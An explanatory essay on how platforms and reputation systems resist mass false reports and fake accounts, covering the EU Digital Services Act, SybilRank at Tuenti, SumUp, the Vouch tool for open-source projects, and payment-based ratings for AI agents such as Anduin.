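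In the same half-year, Google took about 100 actions for every 100 notices about Maps, but 57 for every 100 about YouTube. The German default rule probably accounts for much of the gap.

Article 23 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* reproduces, requires platforms to stop processing notices and appeals from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must give a warning first, judge each case individually, and limit the suspension to a reasonable period, which protects honest people who are sometimes wrong.

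Google has rarely used the rule against accusers. In the first half of 2025, it suspended 67 of them, one for every 25,000 notices it received. Over the same period, it suspended 40,355 Google Shopping users for filing unfounded appeals. The rule thus affected people who contested decisions far more often than people who made accusations, though the suspended Shopping users may well have been wasting Google's time. KPMG compared the independent audits that the DSA requires and lists Article 23 among the provisions that drew the most negative opinions.

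Article 23 works best against a sender who keeps the same name. In *Transparency Report Update* (2026), Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, describes a firm called Enforcity that sent large numbers of AI-generated copyright notices about material Automattic did not host. Automattic processed 838 unusable reports from Enforcity in half a year and suspects that such firms are paid per report. The notices relied on American copyright law, but a warning followed by a suspension would suit such a sender. That penalty would do little against an attacker who sends ten notices from each of 980 accounts and replaces every account that gets a warning.

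The DSA also requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", which are expert organisations certified by national regulators. A flood of anonymous reports therefore does not delay these notices. The system resembles weighting reporters by accuracy, except that a regulator checks each organisation beforehand, so an attacker cannot earn priority by correctly reporting spam.

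The priority lane for trusted flaggers handles few notices and does not always work. Only 28 of the nearly 1.7 million notices that Google received in the first half of 2025 came from trusted flaggers. The German consumer federation vzbv became one in June 2025 and reported fake shops, unsafe products and similar content on 13 platforms that year. According to vzbv's *Trusted flagger* (2026), platforms deleted about half of what the federation reported, and some answered late or not at all.

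Reports from ordinary users can fare much worse. For Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored*, researchers reported 125 posts on X that clearly violated EU sanctions, such as programmes from the Russian state broadcaster RT. X acknowledged 57% of the reports and acted on one post. Ignoring nearly every report keeps mass reporting from working, but it also leaves true complaints unresolved.

### What appeals correct

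A user who loses a post or an account to false reports can appeal, and appeals often succeed. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* cites the European Commission's count that users contested 165 million moderation decisions with the platforms over two years and won about 30% of the time. But most decisions go unchallenged. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion decisions in one recent six-month period alone.

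Suspended accounts seem harder to recover than deleted posts. In the first half of 2025, Google reversed 7% of the decisions it reconsidered in a category that consists largely of terminated Google accounts, compared with 61% on Maps. Account terminations may be more accurate to begin with, or Google may examine those appeals less closely, but the figures aren't enough to tell which.

Independent review should help settle this, but platforms often withhold the evidence. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other services. In the nearly 3,000 cases where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up, so platforms made many mistakes of both kinds, at least in disputed cases.

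In the other 72% of its decisions, the Centre never saw the content. In those cases it decided for the user by default, but its decisions are not binding, so a platform can withhold the evidence, lose the case and change nothing. This mostly affected people who had lost their accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in about 35% of those.

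Decisions took 65 days on average, so a successful false report can silence someone for two months even if the appeal works. That may be all an attacker wants before an election or a trial. The Centre does not cover X or accept disputes about impersonation, so it could not have helped Hui with either the restriction on his account or the accounts that copied it.

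## Trust networks: SybilRank at Tuenti and vouching in open source

A platform can't use past accuracy to judge an account that has never reported anyone, but it can use a trust network to see who has connected themselves to the accuser. Yu, Kaminsky and Gibbons used this idea in SybilGuard, a protocol they built in 2006. They reasoned that an attacker can create any number of accounts but has to win each link from an honest person to one of those accounts separately. If these links, called attack edges, are rare, a platform can limit what a thousand fake accusers achieve without knowing which ones are fake.

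### Why a score that treats all accounts alike can be copied

Many formulas that use links don't get this protection. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil identities. A function is symmetric if, as Traupman puts it, relabelling the accounts leaves the reputations unchanged, which means that only the pattern of links matters. PageRank, the formula behind Google's early search engine, is symmetric. It ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

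Copying the network defeats such a function. Suppose a site has 1,000 members, Maria has the highest score, and the attacker ranks somewhere in the middle. The attacker creates 1,000 new accounts, one for each member, and gives them the same links to one another that the real members have. A symmetric function can't distinguish the copy from the original, so Maria's double gets the same score as Maria. The attacker now has an account tied for first place, and no honest person had to link to it. After nine copies, the attacker holds nine of the ten best scores. If the site weights complaints by score, Maria's doubles can outvote her nine to one. The only symmetric functions this attack doesn't defeat are those that give everybody the same score, which makes them useless.

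Limiting the number of accounts an attacker can add would not protect a symmetric function. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even when the attacker can add only one account.

A function can avoid the theorem's result by measuring trust from a chosen account. Suppose the site's staff know a member called Ana and let all trust start with her. The copied network contains a double of Ana, but no trust starts in the copy and no link leads to it from the original, so every account in the copy scores zero. This brings back a central authority, as Douceur's proof would suggest, but the authority only has to be right about a few accounts.

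Choosing a starting point is not enough. Loiseau gives the example of maximum flow, which scores an account by how much trust could reach it from the start if each link carried a limited amount. Extra accounts cannot raise an attacker's score. But if some members' trust passes through the attacker's account, the attacker can overtake them by withdrawing the links to them. Ranking accounts by their shortest path from the start prevents this too, because anyone reached through the attacker is already further away. But if one of Ana's friends carelessly linked to the attacker, the attacker would be two steps from the start and ahead of most honest members.

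### How SybilRank spreads trust

SybilRank ranks the accounts on a social network by how likely they are to be fake. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues presented it in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). It works in four steps:

1. Software divides the network into communities. Staff inspect a few accounts in each and choose real ones as seeds, which share all the trust equally at the start.
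2. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends and receives whatever they send.
3. The rounds stop early, after a number proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts.
4. SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result. Staff then inspect accounts from the bottom of the list.

If *T*(*u*) is the trust that account *u* holds and *d*(*u*) is its number of friends, the trust of account *v* after the next round is

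*T*′(*v*) = Σ *T*(*u*) / *d*(*u*), summed over all friends *u* of *v*.

A network of seven accounts is small enough to work through by hand. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are real people who are all friends with one another. An attacker runs three fake accounts, which are also all friends with one another. Dan has accepted a friend request from one of them, Fake 1, and that friendship is the only attack edge. Ana and Ben are the seeds and start with 216 units of trust each.

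| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 per friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 216 | 72 | 108 | 88 | 29.3 |
| Ben | 3 | 216 | 72 | 108 | 88 | 29.3 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0 | 144 | 84 | 96 | 32.0 |
| Dan | 4 | 0 | 144 | 96 | 112 | 28.0 |
| Fake 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 24 | 8.0 |
| Fake 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fake 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |

After round 1, Dan has 144 units of trust and four friends, so he sends 36 to each, including Fake 1, and this is the first trust to reach the fakes. After three rounds, every real person has at least 28 units per friend, and no fake has more than 8.

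The rounds have to stop early because, if they continued indefinitely, trust would spread until every account, real or fake, had 21.6 units per friend. Dividing each account's trust by its number of friends prevents the attacker from raising a fake account's rank by linking it to hundreds of others.

Adding fakes doesn't help the attacker, because at most 60 of the 432 units can cross Dan's link in three rounds, and even a thousand fakes would have to share those 60. The attacker does gain from more attack edges. If Fake 2 also befriends Cleo and Fake 3 befriends Ben, Fake 3 ends up with 19.3 units per friend after three rounds, more than the 16.7 for Ben, who is a seed.

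Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. In a network of *n* accounts with *g* attack edges, the number of fakes that rank above real users is at most on the order of *g* log *n*, however many fakes there are. The proof assumes that the attack edges are placed at random and that real users are well enough connected for trust to spread evenly among them in the few rounds the algorithm runs.

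Older methods that start from trusted accounts give weaker protection. PageRank can send some trust back to a trusted set of pages in every round, and EigenTrust, a reputation system for file sharing, does something similar. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009), Tran, Min and colleagues point out that if a fraction ε of the trust returns each round, Sybil identities can still multiply an account's score by 1/ε. Cao and colleagues tested EigenTrust with ε set to 15%, which allows a nearly sevenfold increase. In most of their simulated attacks, EigenTrust made at least 20% more errors of both kinds than SybilRank.

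### The test at Tuenti

Tuenti had about 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendship links when Cao and colleagues ranked its accounts using data from August 2011. Fourteen full-time employees inspected accounts by hand. Users filed about 12,000 abuse reports a day, and only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake.

The researchers inspected the 2,000 accounts that SybilRank placed lowest, and all of them were fake. They also checked random samples of 100 from each successive group of 50,000. Every account sampled from the lowest group was fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000 overall. At 350 accounts an hour, staff would need about 570 hours to check those 200,000 and would find about 180,000 fakes. Finding that many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

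The 5% counts only fake accounts, so the other 95% of user reports weren't necessarily wrong. A correct complaint about a real person who bullied someone would count as a failure. A report can reveal what an account did, while SybilRank uses only the account's connections. SybilRank might help a moderator decide whose reports to read first, but a well-connected person can still submit a false report.

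Tuenti was also a favourable place for the test. It admitted people only by invitation, so every fake account had at least one link, to whoever invited it. The researchers removed links from accounts with an extremely high number of friends and put off assessing very recent accounts. They estimated how many fakes SybilRank had missed, but Tuenti's confidentiality rules kept them from publishing the figure.

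Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to fakes that had befriended many real users and so ranked among them. Staff therefore could not suspend everyone below a cut-off without checking the accounts first.

### One vote per attack edge

SybilRank ranks accounts, but a review site or report queue also has to decide how many votes to count. Tran and colleagues designed SumUp for this. The site chooses a trusted account as the vote collector, and a vote counts only if it can reach the collector along a chain of trust links. Most links can carry only one vote per item, so a thousand fake accounts behind a single attack edge usually get only one vote through.

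If every link carried only one vote, a collector with 20 friends could count at most 20 votes. SumUp lets links near the collector carry more by handing out tickets. With six tickets and two friends, the collector sends three to each. Each friend keeps one and passes the other two outward, and so on until the tickets run out. A link can carry one vote plus one for each ticket that passed along it. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number whenever the votes it collects exceed half the tickets.

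Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on friendship data from YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network of 3 million accounts. They added ten malicious accounts and linked each to ten honest users, creating 100 links between malicious and honest accounts, or "attack edges". On average, about one false vote got through per attack edge, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. SumUp collected over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. On real votes from Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, SumUp flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers judged that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong evidence of Sybil attacks.

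A limit of one vote per attack edge protects popular targets much better than small ones. Suppose an attacker uses 50 attack edges to leave one-star ratings. A shop with 4,000 ratings and an average of 4.6 would still show 4.6 after rounding, while a shop with 40 ratings and the same average would fall to 2.6. The limit applies separately to each item, so the attacker can do the same to every small shop on the site. And if an attack edge is next to the collector, where links carry many votes, a large part of the total may be false.

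### When people befriend fakes

SybilRank and SumUp both limit the damage per attack edge, so their value depends on how many of these edges an attacker can get. *Íntegro* (2015) argues that fakes can use simple social tricks to befriend many real users. *Social Turing Tests*, which used known fake accounts from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren, describes realistic fakes that befriend legitimate users and evade most automated detection.

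Íntegro addresses this by predicting which real users are likely to accept a fake and letting less trust pass through them. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. In the parts of the list where the gap was that large, SybilRank's precision must have been 10% or lower, far below the 90% of 2011. Íntegro's predictions need only be better than random. But it reduces the trust of innocent people because they seem gullible, and they may be the likeliest victims of fraud. If a site weighted complaints by this trust, theirs would count for less.

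Another objection is that fake accounts in practice may not form a cluster. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied fake accounts that Renren had identified. Cao and colleagues discuss earlier results from Renren, in which about 70% of the detected fakes had no links to other fakes. They reply that SybilRank requires only that fakes have few links to real users, and does not depend on how fakes connect to one another. They also found that fakes at Tuenti were rarely isolated.

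Their reply is right about the algorithm but doesn't fully answer the objection. If a fake on Renren had only real friends, every one of its links was an attack edge. In a simulation by Cao and colleagues with 10,000 real Facebook accounts and 5,000 fakes, 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three fakes, lowered the chance that a random real user outranked a random fake to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

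Attackers can also choose where to place their links. Cao and colleagues found that SybilRank did worse when the attack edges were close to a seed, although it held up better than the alternatives. Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and others showing that attacks at the edge of a network, where real users have few links, defeat such methods.

Real users are somewhat selective about friend requests, however. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that relies on people responding differently to requests from fakes and from real users. When new accounts had sent only a few requests, it had a better than 90% chance of ranking a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user. Refused requests are therefore useful evidence, but SybilRank does not use them because it works only from accepted friendships.

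These studies date from before AI agents could hold a conversation for months, as Schroeder and colleagues expect them to do. People probably find it easier to refuse a fake that sends requests to strangers and then falls silent than one that has spent half a year answering questions in a gardening group. Even a low acceptance rate could be enough to weaken SybilRank. If 1,000 agents each send 100 requests over several months and people accept 5% of them, the attacker gets 5,000 attack edges, or five per fake. That is about 17 times the ratio that weakened SybilRank in the Facebook simulation, though these rates are assumptions and the networks would differ.

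Platforms can respond by counting fewer links. Cao and colleagues suggest using only strong relationships, such as those between people who have each put the other in a circle of close contacts. SumUp counts at most three incoming links per account, so an agent with 50 real friends gains no more than an agent with three. Both measures make attacks harder, but they also discard real friendships. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes links that record payments, so an attacker would have to pay for links instead of gaining them through conversation.

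### How far distrust should spread

If Ana trusts Ben's judgement and Ben trusts Cleo, Ana has some reason to trust Cleo. Distrust doesn't pass along in the same way. Suppose Ana distrusts Rob, and Rob distrusts Sue. Multiplying the two negatives gives a positive, which implies that Ana should trust Sue. A fraudster could then make one account notorious and have it attack a second, which would gain trust from the attack. Adding the negatives instead implies that Ana should distrust Sue too, so an account that everyone knows to be dishonest could still ruin other people's reputations.

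Ana can sensibly conclude nothing about Sue from Rob's opinion of her. Guha, Kumar and colleagues tested a rule based on this idea in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (2004), using data from the product review site Epinions, where about 130,000 people had made some 800,000 statements of trust or distrust. Under this rule, trust could pass along many links, but distrust passed along only one, and a distrusted person's own judgements were ignored. Their best-performing method for predicting whom people would trust used this rule.

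That leaves accusations by people Ana does trust. If Ben distrusts Sue, Ana should probably be warier of Sue, but not of Sue's friends, who may not know what she did. Spreading the blame to them would also let an attacker harm honest people by befriending them with a fake account and then getting it caught.

An accusation can also be weighted by how much trust reaches the accuser. Three accounts in the seven-account network are fake, so their distrust marks would make up 43% of the total if every account's mark counted equally. With one attack edge, the fake accounts hold only 48 of the 432 units of trust, so weighting the marks by trust would cut their share to 11%. With three attack edges, their share would be 32%.

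SumUp is harsher. When the collector finds that a vote was malicious, SumUp penalises every link on the path to the voter, because punishing only the fake account is pointless when the attacker can create another. Links that carry many votes get a smaller penalty each time, because even links between honest users will sometimes pass on a false vote if they are near the collector. By default, SumUp removes a link with room for one vote after its sixth penalty.

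This eventually removes the attack edges, but some honest people also lose their votes. If Dan befriended a fake account, the links that lead to Dan also accumulate penalties. Tran and colleagues expect this to happen to him at most once per attacker, because SumUp removes the attack edge too. SumUp also slowly restores the links it has removed. They say the collector should penalise only votes that are objectively false, such as a recommendation of a file that contains a virus. Most accusations against people have no such test. If a moderator wrongly rejected a true complaint, this method would punish the accuser and the people who vouched for them.

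Some disagreements about a person have no single right answer. Prost cites a study of Epinions by Massa and Avesani, who found that a significant share of users were trusted by some people and distrusted by others. Computing a separate score from each reader's own contacts would show this disagreement, which a single score for everybody would hide. But readers might then see only the accusations that their friends already believe.

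### Vouch and shared denouncements

Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool for open-source projects, in February 2026. Willison, in *7th February 2026*, linked it to a "deluge of worthless AI-generated PRs" (pull requests, or proposed code changes). A project's maintainers keep a plain text file of people they vouch for and people they denounce. Software checks the author of each proposed change against the file and can automatically close changes from anyone they haven't vouched for. A project can instead admit strangers and block only people it has denounced.

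To denounce someone, a maintainer writes "denounce" and the person's username in a comment, optionally with a reason. Hashimoto's documentation for the tool, *Vouch*, lets each project decide who deserves a denouncement and what the consequences are. It doesn't mention notifying the accused, an expiry date or an appeal process, though maintainers can delete an entry.

Within one project, Vouch resists Sybil identities very well. Only people who can already change the project's code can vouch or denounce through comments, so creating a thousand accounts gives an attacker no extra say. In effect, the maintainers are the seeds, and trust extends only one step from them. A false denouncement has to come from a maintainer who is mistaken, malicious or deceived.

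The risk grows when projects share their lists. Vouch can read other projects' files, including the names of people they have denounced. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* presents sharing as a convenience, since contributors don't need to find someone to vouch for them at every project. But one maintainer's rash denunciation can also shut somebody out of dozens of projects.

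Errors add up when projects rely on one another's denouncements. Suppose each project wrongly denounces one honest contributor in a thousand, and an honest programmer has worked with 50 projects that all read one another's lists. The chance that at least one has wrongly denounced the programmer is about 5%, and one denouncement is enough to block the programmer from all 50. If blocking required denouncements from two projects, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

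Requiring two denouncements would also let more spammers through. If a spammer bothers five projects and each has a 30% chance of denouncing him, he gets at least one denouncement 83% of the time, but two or more only 47% of the time. The second denouncement also has to be independent. If a project copies a name from another project's list into its own, the two entries are still one accusation. Shared lists would need to record where each entry came from, so that a reader could count the original accusers and remove all the copies when an accuser retracts.

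A false denouncement also hurts an honest person more than a true one hurts a spammer. If a project admits strangers and blocks only denounced accounts, a spammer can open a new account and carry on. A programmer with ten years of work under one username would lose that record by doing the same.

Projects that use Vouch choose whose lists to read, which gives them the starting point that Cheng and Friedman's theorem requires. A later tool, which rosslazer describes in *Show HN*, removes that starting point. It is an index that collects every Vouch file on GitHub and computes one score for each user. Vouches from projects with more stars, GitHub's version of likes, count for more. The next step would be to let Vouch approve contributors automatically based on this score. But anyone can create projects, write Vouch files for them and add stars from other accounts. If the index uses only these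 public patterns, it is symmetric, and an attacker can copy whatever earns a high score. Denouncements would be just as easy to fake if the index counted them.

### Newcomers without connections

All these systems disadvantage people who know nobody. Suppose Eva joins the small network in place of the three fakes, and Dan is her only friend. After three rounds she has 24 units of trust per friend, less than any of the other four but well above the 6 to 8 that the fakes had. If she had no friends, she would receive no trust at all. SumUp would not count her vote either, because no path would lead from her to the collector.

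This is tolerable when SybilRank only decides whose account staff should inspect, since an inspector can see that Eva is real. At Tuenti, the delay in ranking very recent accounts even protected newcomers from false suspicion. The same delay would do harm in a system that decides whose complaints count, because someone who opens an account to report a fraud would have to make friends before the report counted.

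If moderators gave priority to well-connected reporters during a flood of false reports, they would reach very few of the honest strangers. Giving priority to reporters with good records has the same drawback. Reserving some of the moderators' time for strangers would help only a little, because moderators can't use the network to tell which strangers to believe. They would need other evidence, such as a receipt.

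Open-source projects face the same problem when they recruit. Matplotlib set aside easy tasks so that beginners could learn. A project that closes every change from an unknown author turns such beginners away. A beginner can ask a maintainer for a vouch in a comment, but an AI agent can write an equally friendly request. Blocking only denounced accounts keeps the project open to beginners, but it also lets in every spammer with a new username.

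As a compromise, a project could let each unknown author have one open proposal at a time, much as curl limits everyone to two, and vouch for the author once a maintainer has accepted a change. Beginners could then earn trust through their work, without having to know someone in the project. An attacker with many accounts could still send one proposal from each. The project would therefore also need to limit how many proposals from strangers it considers each week, and beginners would have to wait whenever agents filled that quota.

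## Ratings drawn from payment records: a market of AI agents

In November 2026, Ramji and colleagues at the research arm of Circle, a digital currency company, proposed a system of payment links called Anduin. It rates sellers by the payments customers have already made and does not use reviews.

The customers are AI agents that buy data, computing power and other services online. Most pay through the x402 protocol. When an agent requests a service, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary transfers the money on a blockchain, a public ledger. The median payment is one cent, so an independent evaluator who charges at least a dollar to check each delivery would cost at least a hundred times as much as the typical purchase. Circle's *Agent Marketplace*, which is already running, instead screens every service it lists.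 Anduin is a research proposal for markets that anyone can join.

### Voluntary ratings at a quarter of a cent

Agents can already leave reviews on blockchains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and rating them. They found about 155,000 ratings posted on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. The standard stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

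A rating under this standard can be almost any number, positive or negative. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *a*, a single new rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *a*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, the median cost of moving an agent's average rating across 90, up or down, was $0.0027, the fee for one rating. This is the median cost of manipulating an average, though Ramji and colleagues cite it as the cost of manipulating a median score. They also say there were fewer than 4,000 ratings in total, which is true only of Ethereum.

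Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop the most extreme attacks, but false accusations would still be cheap. Even for the agent with the most ratings, 171 zeros would bring the average below 90, and they would cost 46 cents at the Base price. A median would be harder to shift if agents had many ratings, but rated agents on Base had only about four each, so five false ratings would usually outnumber the rest.

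Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by grouping reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. This flagged 91% of the reviewers on Base. Removing their ratings would have left 87% of the rated agents there with none. But a shared source of money does not prove a shared owner, because companies that manage agents' wallets also fund many wallets from one account.

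Some of the flagged ratings lowered their targets' scores. On BNB Smart Chain, among the 154 agents that also had ratings from other accounts, the flagged ratings reduced an agent's average score by a median of 9.1 points. This could be bad-mouthing, but it could also happen without any intent to harm, because most ratings on that blockchain were between 70 and 80, which would pull down a high average, and many looked automated.

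On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had no evidence of a purchase or a completed task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or task that others can verify. Anduin goes further and bases its ratings only on payments.

### How Anduin scores a new seller

Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking of the sellers it has not yet tried. In the paper's worked example, a buyer has paid one seller $4. Suppose that seller is a map service and the buyer is now considering a translation service. Two other customers of the map service have already used the translation service. One paid each service $8, and the other paid each $1.

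These payments form a route from the buyer to the map service, then to a fellow customer and then to the translation service. Each payment is like a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. The score is the maximum flow from the buyer to the new seller through all the pipes at once.

Ramji and colleagues tested three versions of this score:

- **Plain flow** gives the translation service a score of 4. The two fellow customers could carry 9 between them, but everything first has to pass through the buyer's $4 pipe.
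- **Summed flow** gives each fellow customer a separate copy of the buyer's pipe. The larger customer can then carry 4 and the smaller one 1, for a score of 5.
- **Amplified flow** multiplies the width of the buyer's pipe by the number of fellow customers who have paid both services. Two customers have, so the pipe widens to 8, and the score is 8.

Under plain flow, a seller's score cannot exceed the buyer's total spending with sellers the buyer already uses. Many sellers reach that ceiling and tie, so this version is poor for choosing among them. The other two versions give a seller more credit when several customers have chosen it.

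### Why extra accounts do not raise the score

Suppose an attacker wants a fake translation service to rank highly, and its accounts spend a total of *m* dollars with honest sellers. Ramji and colleagues proved that the fake service's score cannot exceed *m* under any of the three versions. The proof takes three steps:

1. Every route to the fake service ends with a payment to it from a fellow customer. If no honest customer has ever paid the fake service, all these fellow customers are the attacker's own accounts.
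2. An account becomes a fellow customer only by paying a seller that the buyer already uses. If the attacker controls none of those sellers, the money is gone.
3. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. The flow through each of the attacker's accounts is therefore at most what that account has paid to honest sellers, and all the accounts together can carry at most *m*.

The limit still holds under amplified flow, which widens only the buyer's pipes, not those between the honest sellers and the attacker's accounts. The attacker can send payments of any size from its accounts to the fake service, because the money comes back to it, but these payments cannot widen the pipes earlier in the route.

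An attacker with $100 to spend gets a score of at most 100, whether one account spends it all or a thousand accounts spend ten cents each. Using several accounts can help the attacker reach the limit, but not exceed it.

The proof assumes that accounts are free apart from transaction fees, which favours the attacker, but its other two assumptions favour the defender. An attacker who owns a seller that the buyer already uses can create fellow customers almost for free. An attacker can also attract honest customers to the fake service by running it properly for a while or by cheating them. Customers usually pay before they find out whether they will get any service, which weakens Ramji and colleagues' reasoning that an honest customer's payment reflects genuine service.

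### The test on x402 payments

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million over 157 days between March and August 2026. They computed scores from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the following month. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone again in that month. The test covers the 813 of these who chose an established seller they had never used before. Those 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total.

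The researchers also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to rank a fake seller first, or in the top ten, for all 813 buyers. For comparison, they tested a simple popularity ranking and ordinary collaborative filtering, which counts how many fellow customers have paid a seller and ignores the amounts.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's actual choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
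|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Amplified flow was about as accurate as collaborative filtering, and first place cost 23 times as much under amplified flow, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. Its accuracy reached 23.6% when the researchers reduced the influence of very large payments. A random guess would rarely have been right, because the buyers' lists averaged 381 sellers. Collaborative filtering ranked the actual choice above a random alternative 88% of the time, compared with 87% for amplified flow.

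These figures measure how well each method predicts what a buyer will choose, not whether the seller did good work. If many buyers chose a fraudulent seller, a method that predicted those choices would still be counted as correct.

The protection is also much weaker for individual buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that. Beating collaborative filtering would have cost $1.86. The $291 price is low because an attacker only has to outscore the leading seller, whose score can be far below what the buyer spends. Across all 813 buyers, first place cost about $10 per buyer. An attacker who expects to earn more than that from each buyer can treat the cost as advertising.

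*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 137 million x402 payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. It classified 21% as fictitious because accounts had paid themselves or sent money round a closed loop. Another 64% passed between accounts in the same linked group. Some of those groups may be companies moving their customers' money, but the payments still do not show that independent buyers chose a seller.

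Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an account to itself, but they do not report removing payments between linked accounts. Some of the sellers that an attacker has to outscore may therefore have scores that come from their own operators' payments. Attack costs could rise or fall if independent purchases replaced those payments, so the $8,259 figure is better evidence of how the methods compare than of what an attack would cost in a mature market.

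Ling and colleagues also found that the largest sellers share few customers. Anduin needs shared customers to connect a buyer to new sellers. It gives no ratings to a buyer who has never paid anyone.

### What happens to accusations

Ramji and colleagues consider only attackers who promote their own sellers. The consequences described below for accusations are untested inferences from how the score works.

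Anduin does not accept complaints, so false accusations cannot lower a seller's score or affect the ranking, even if a thousand AI agents write convincing ones. An attacker's payments cannot lower a rival's score either, because each new payment adds a pipe or widens one, so the flow to the rival stays the same or grows.

An attacker can still push a rival down the list by placing fake sellers above it. Pushing it out of first place costs as much as taking first place, which is $291 for the largest buyer or $8,259 for all 813 buyers. Pushing it further down costs little more, because the limit of *m* applies to each fake seller separately. Once the attacker's accounts have paid the map service, they can send money to ten fake translation services instead of one. This could move the rival from first place to eleventh for roughly the price of one fake service plus additional fees.

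Anduin could prevent this by dividing each customer's influence among the sellers it pays. But an honest customer with fifty suppliers would then have little influence on any one supplier's ranking.

Cheated buyers cannot warn others, a drawback that Hoffman and colleagues pointed out in systems without negative judgements. Suppose the larger customer in the worked example paid the translation service $8 and received nothing. The payment still counts in the service's favour, so the score stays at 8. In the 90-day version, the payment keeps counting for up to three months after the customer was cheated, and payments from new victims can raise the score further.

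The only negative signal Anduin can detect is that a customer stopped paying. Ramji and colleagues tried a version that counts the separate days on which a customer paid a seller, which gives more weight to returning customers. It ranked the buyer's actual choice first 25.5% of the time, the best result of all. But about half of the customer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment, so a customer who does not return has not necessarily been cheated.

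Other systems also count payments only as endorsements. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) proposes TraceRank, which weights each payment by the payer's existing reputation, so payments from unknown accounts add nothing to a seller's score, however many there are. But if a fraudulent seller tricked a highly reputable agent into paying, that payment would count as an especially strong endorsement.

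Ratings without negative input have an advantage against whitewashing. Sundaresan (2009) notes in *Trust, Reputation, and eCommerce* that changing identity undermines negative but not positive reputation. A seller in Anduin that takes a new name loses its score. But a fraudulent seller with a good score has no reason to take a new name, and its victims have no way to lower that score in Anduin.

### Complaints from paying customers

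One compromise is to accept complaints only from paying customers. This offers little protection when a typical purchase costs a cent, because an attacker could make fifty complaints for 50 cents plus fees. Each complaint should therefore count in proportion to the amount the customer paid.

Suppose a seller has taken $400 from satisfied customers. For complaints to make up 20% of its record by value, an attacker would have to spend $100 with the seller it wants to harm. If a seller instead defrauded 10,000 buyers of one cent each, their complaints would carry the same weight if all of them reported it. But each victim would have almost no influence alone, and many would not bother to complain.

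*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011), a forerunner of Anduin for ordinary online marketplaces, bases trust on the value of purchases. Before a sale, it checks whether enough trust can flow from the buyer to the seller along past successful purchases. It then puts that trust on hold until the buyer gives feedback, so a seller cannot use the same good record to cheat hundreds of people before the first complaint arrives. In a simulation on 90 days of British eBay data, Bazaar flagged sales worth more than £164,000 that later drew negative feedback.

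*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) adapts this idea to AI agents and limits the damage from false complaints. Suppose Eva's agent pays Carl's agent $5 through a chain of trust from Eva to Ben to Carl. The system reserves $5 of trust on each link. If Eva is satisfied, it releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth $5 from her to Carl. If she complains, each link permanently loses $5 of trust. If she doesn't respond in time, the system releases the reserved trust without adding a link.

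An attacker who wants to destroy trust between honest agents first needs a link to one of them. Such a link comes only from paying an honest seller and then giving positive feedback, and a later false complaint uses up that link too. If a chain can have at most *H* links, one has to lead from the attacker to the honest agents, so a complaint can damage at most *H* − 1 links between them. Zhang and colleagues proved that false complaints can destroy at most

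(*H* − 1) × the amount the attacker has paid honest sellers.

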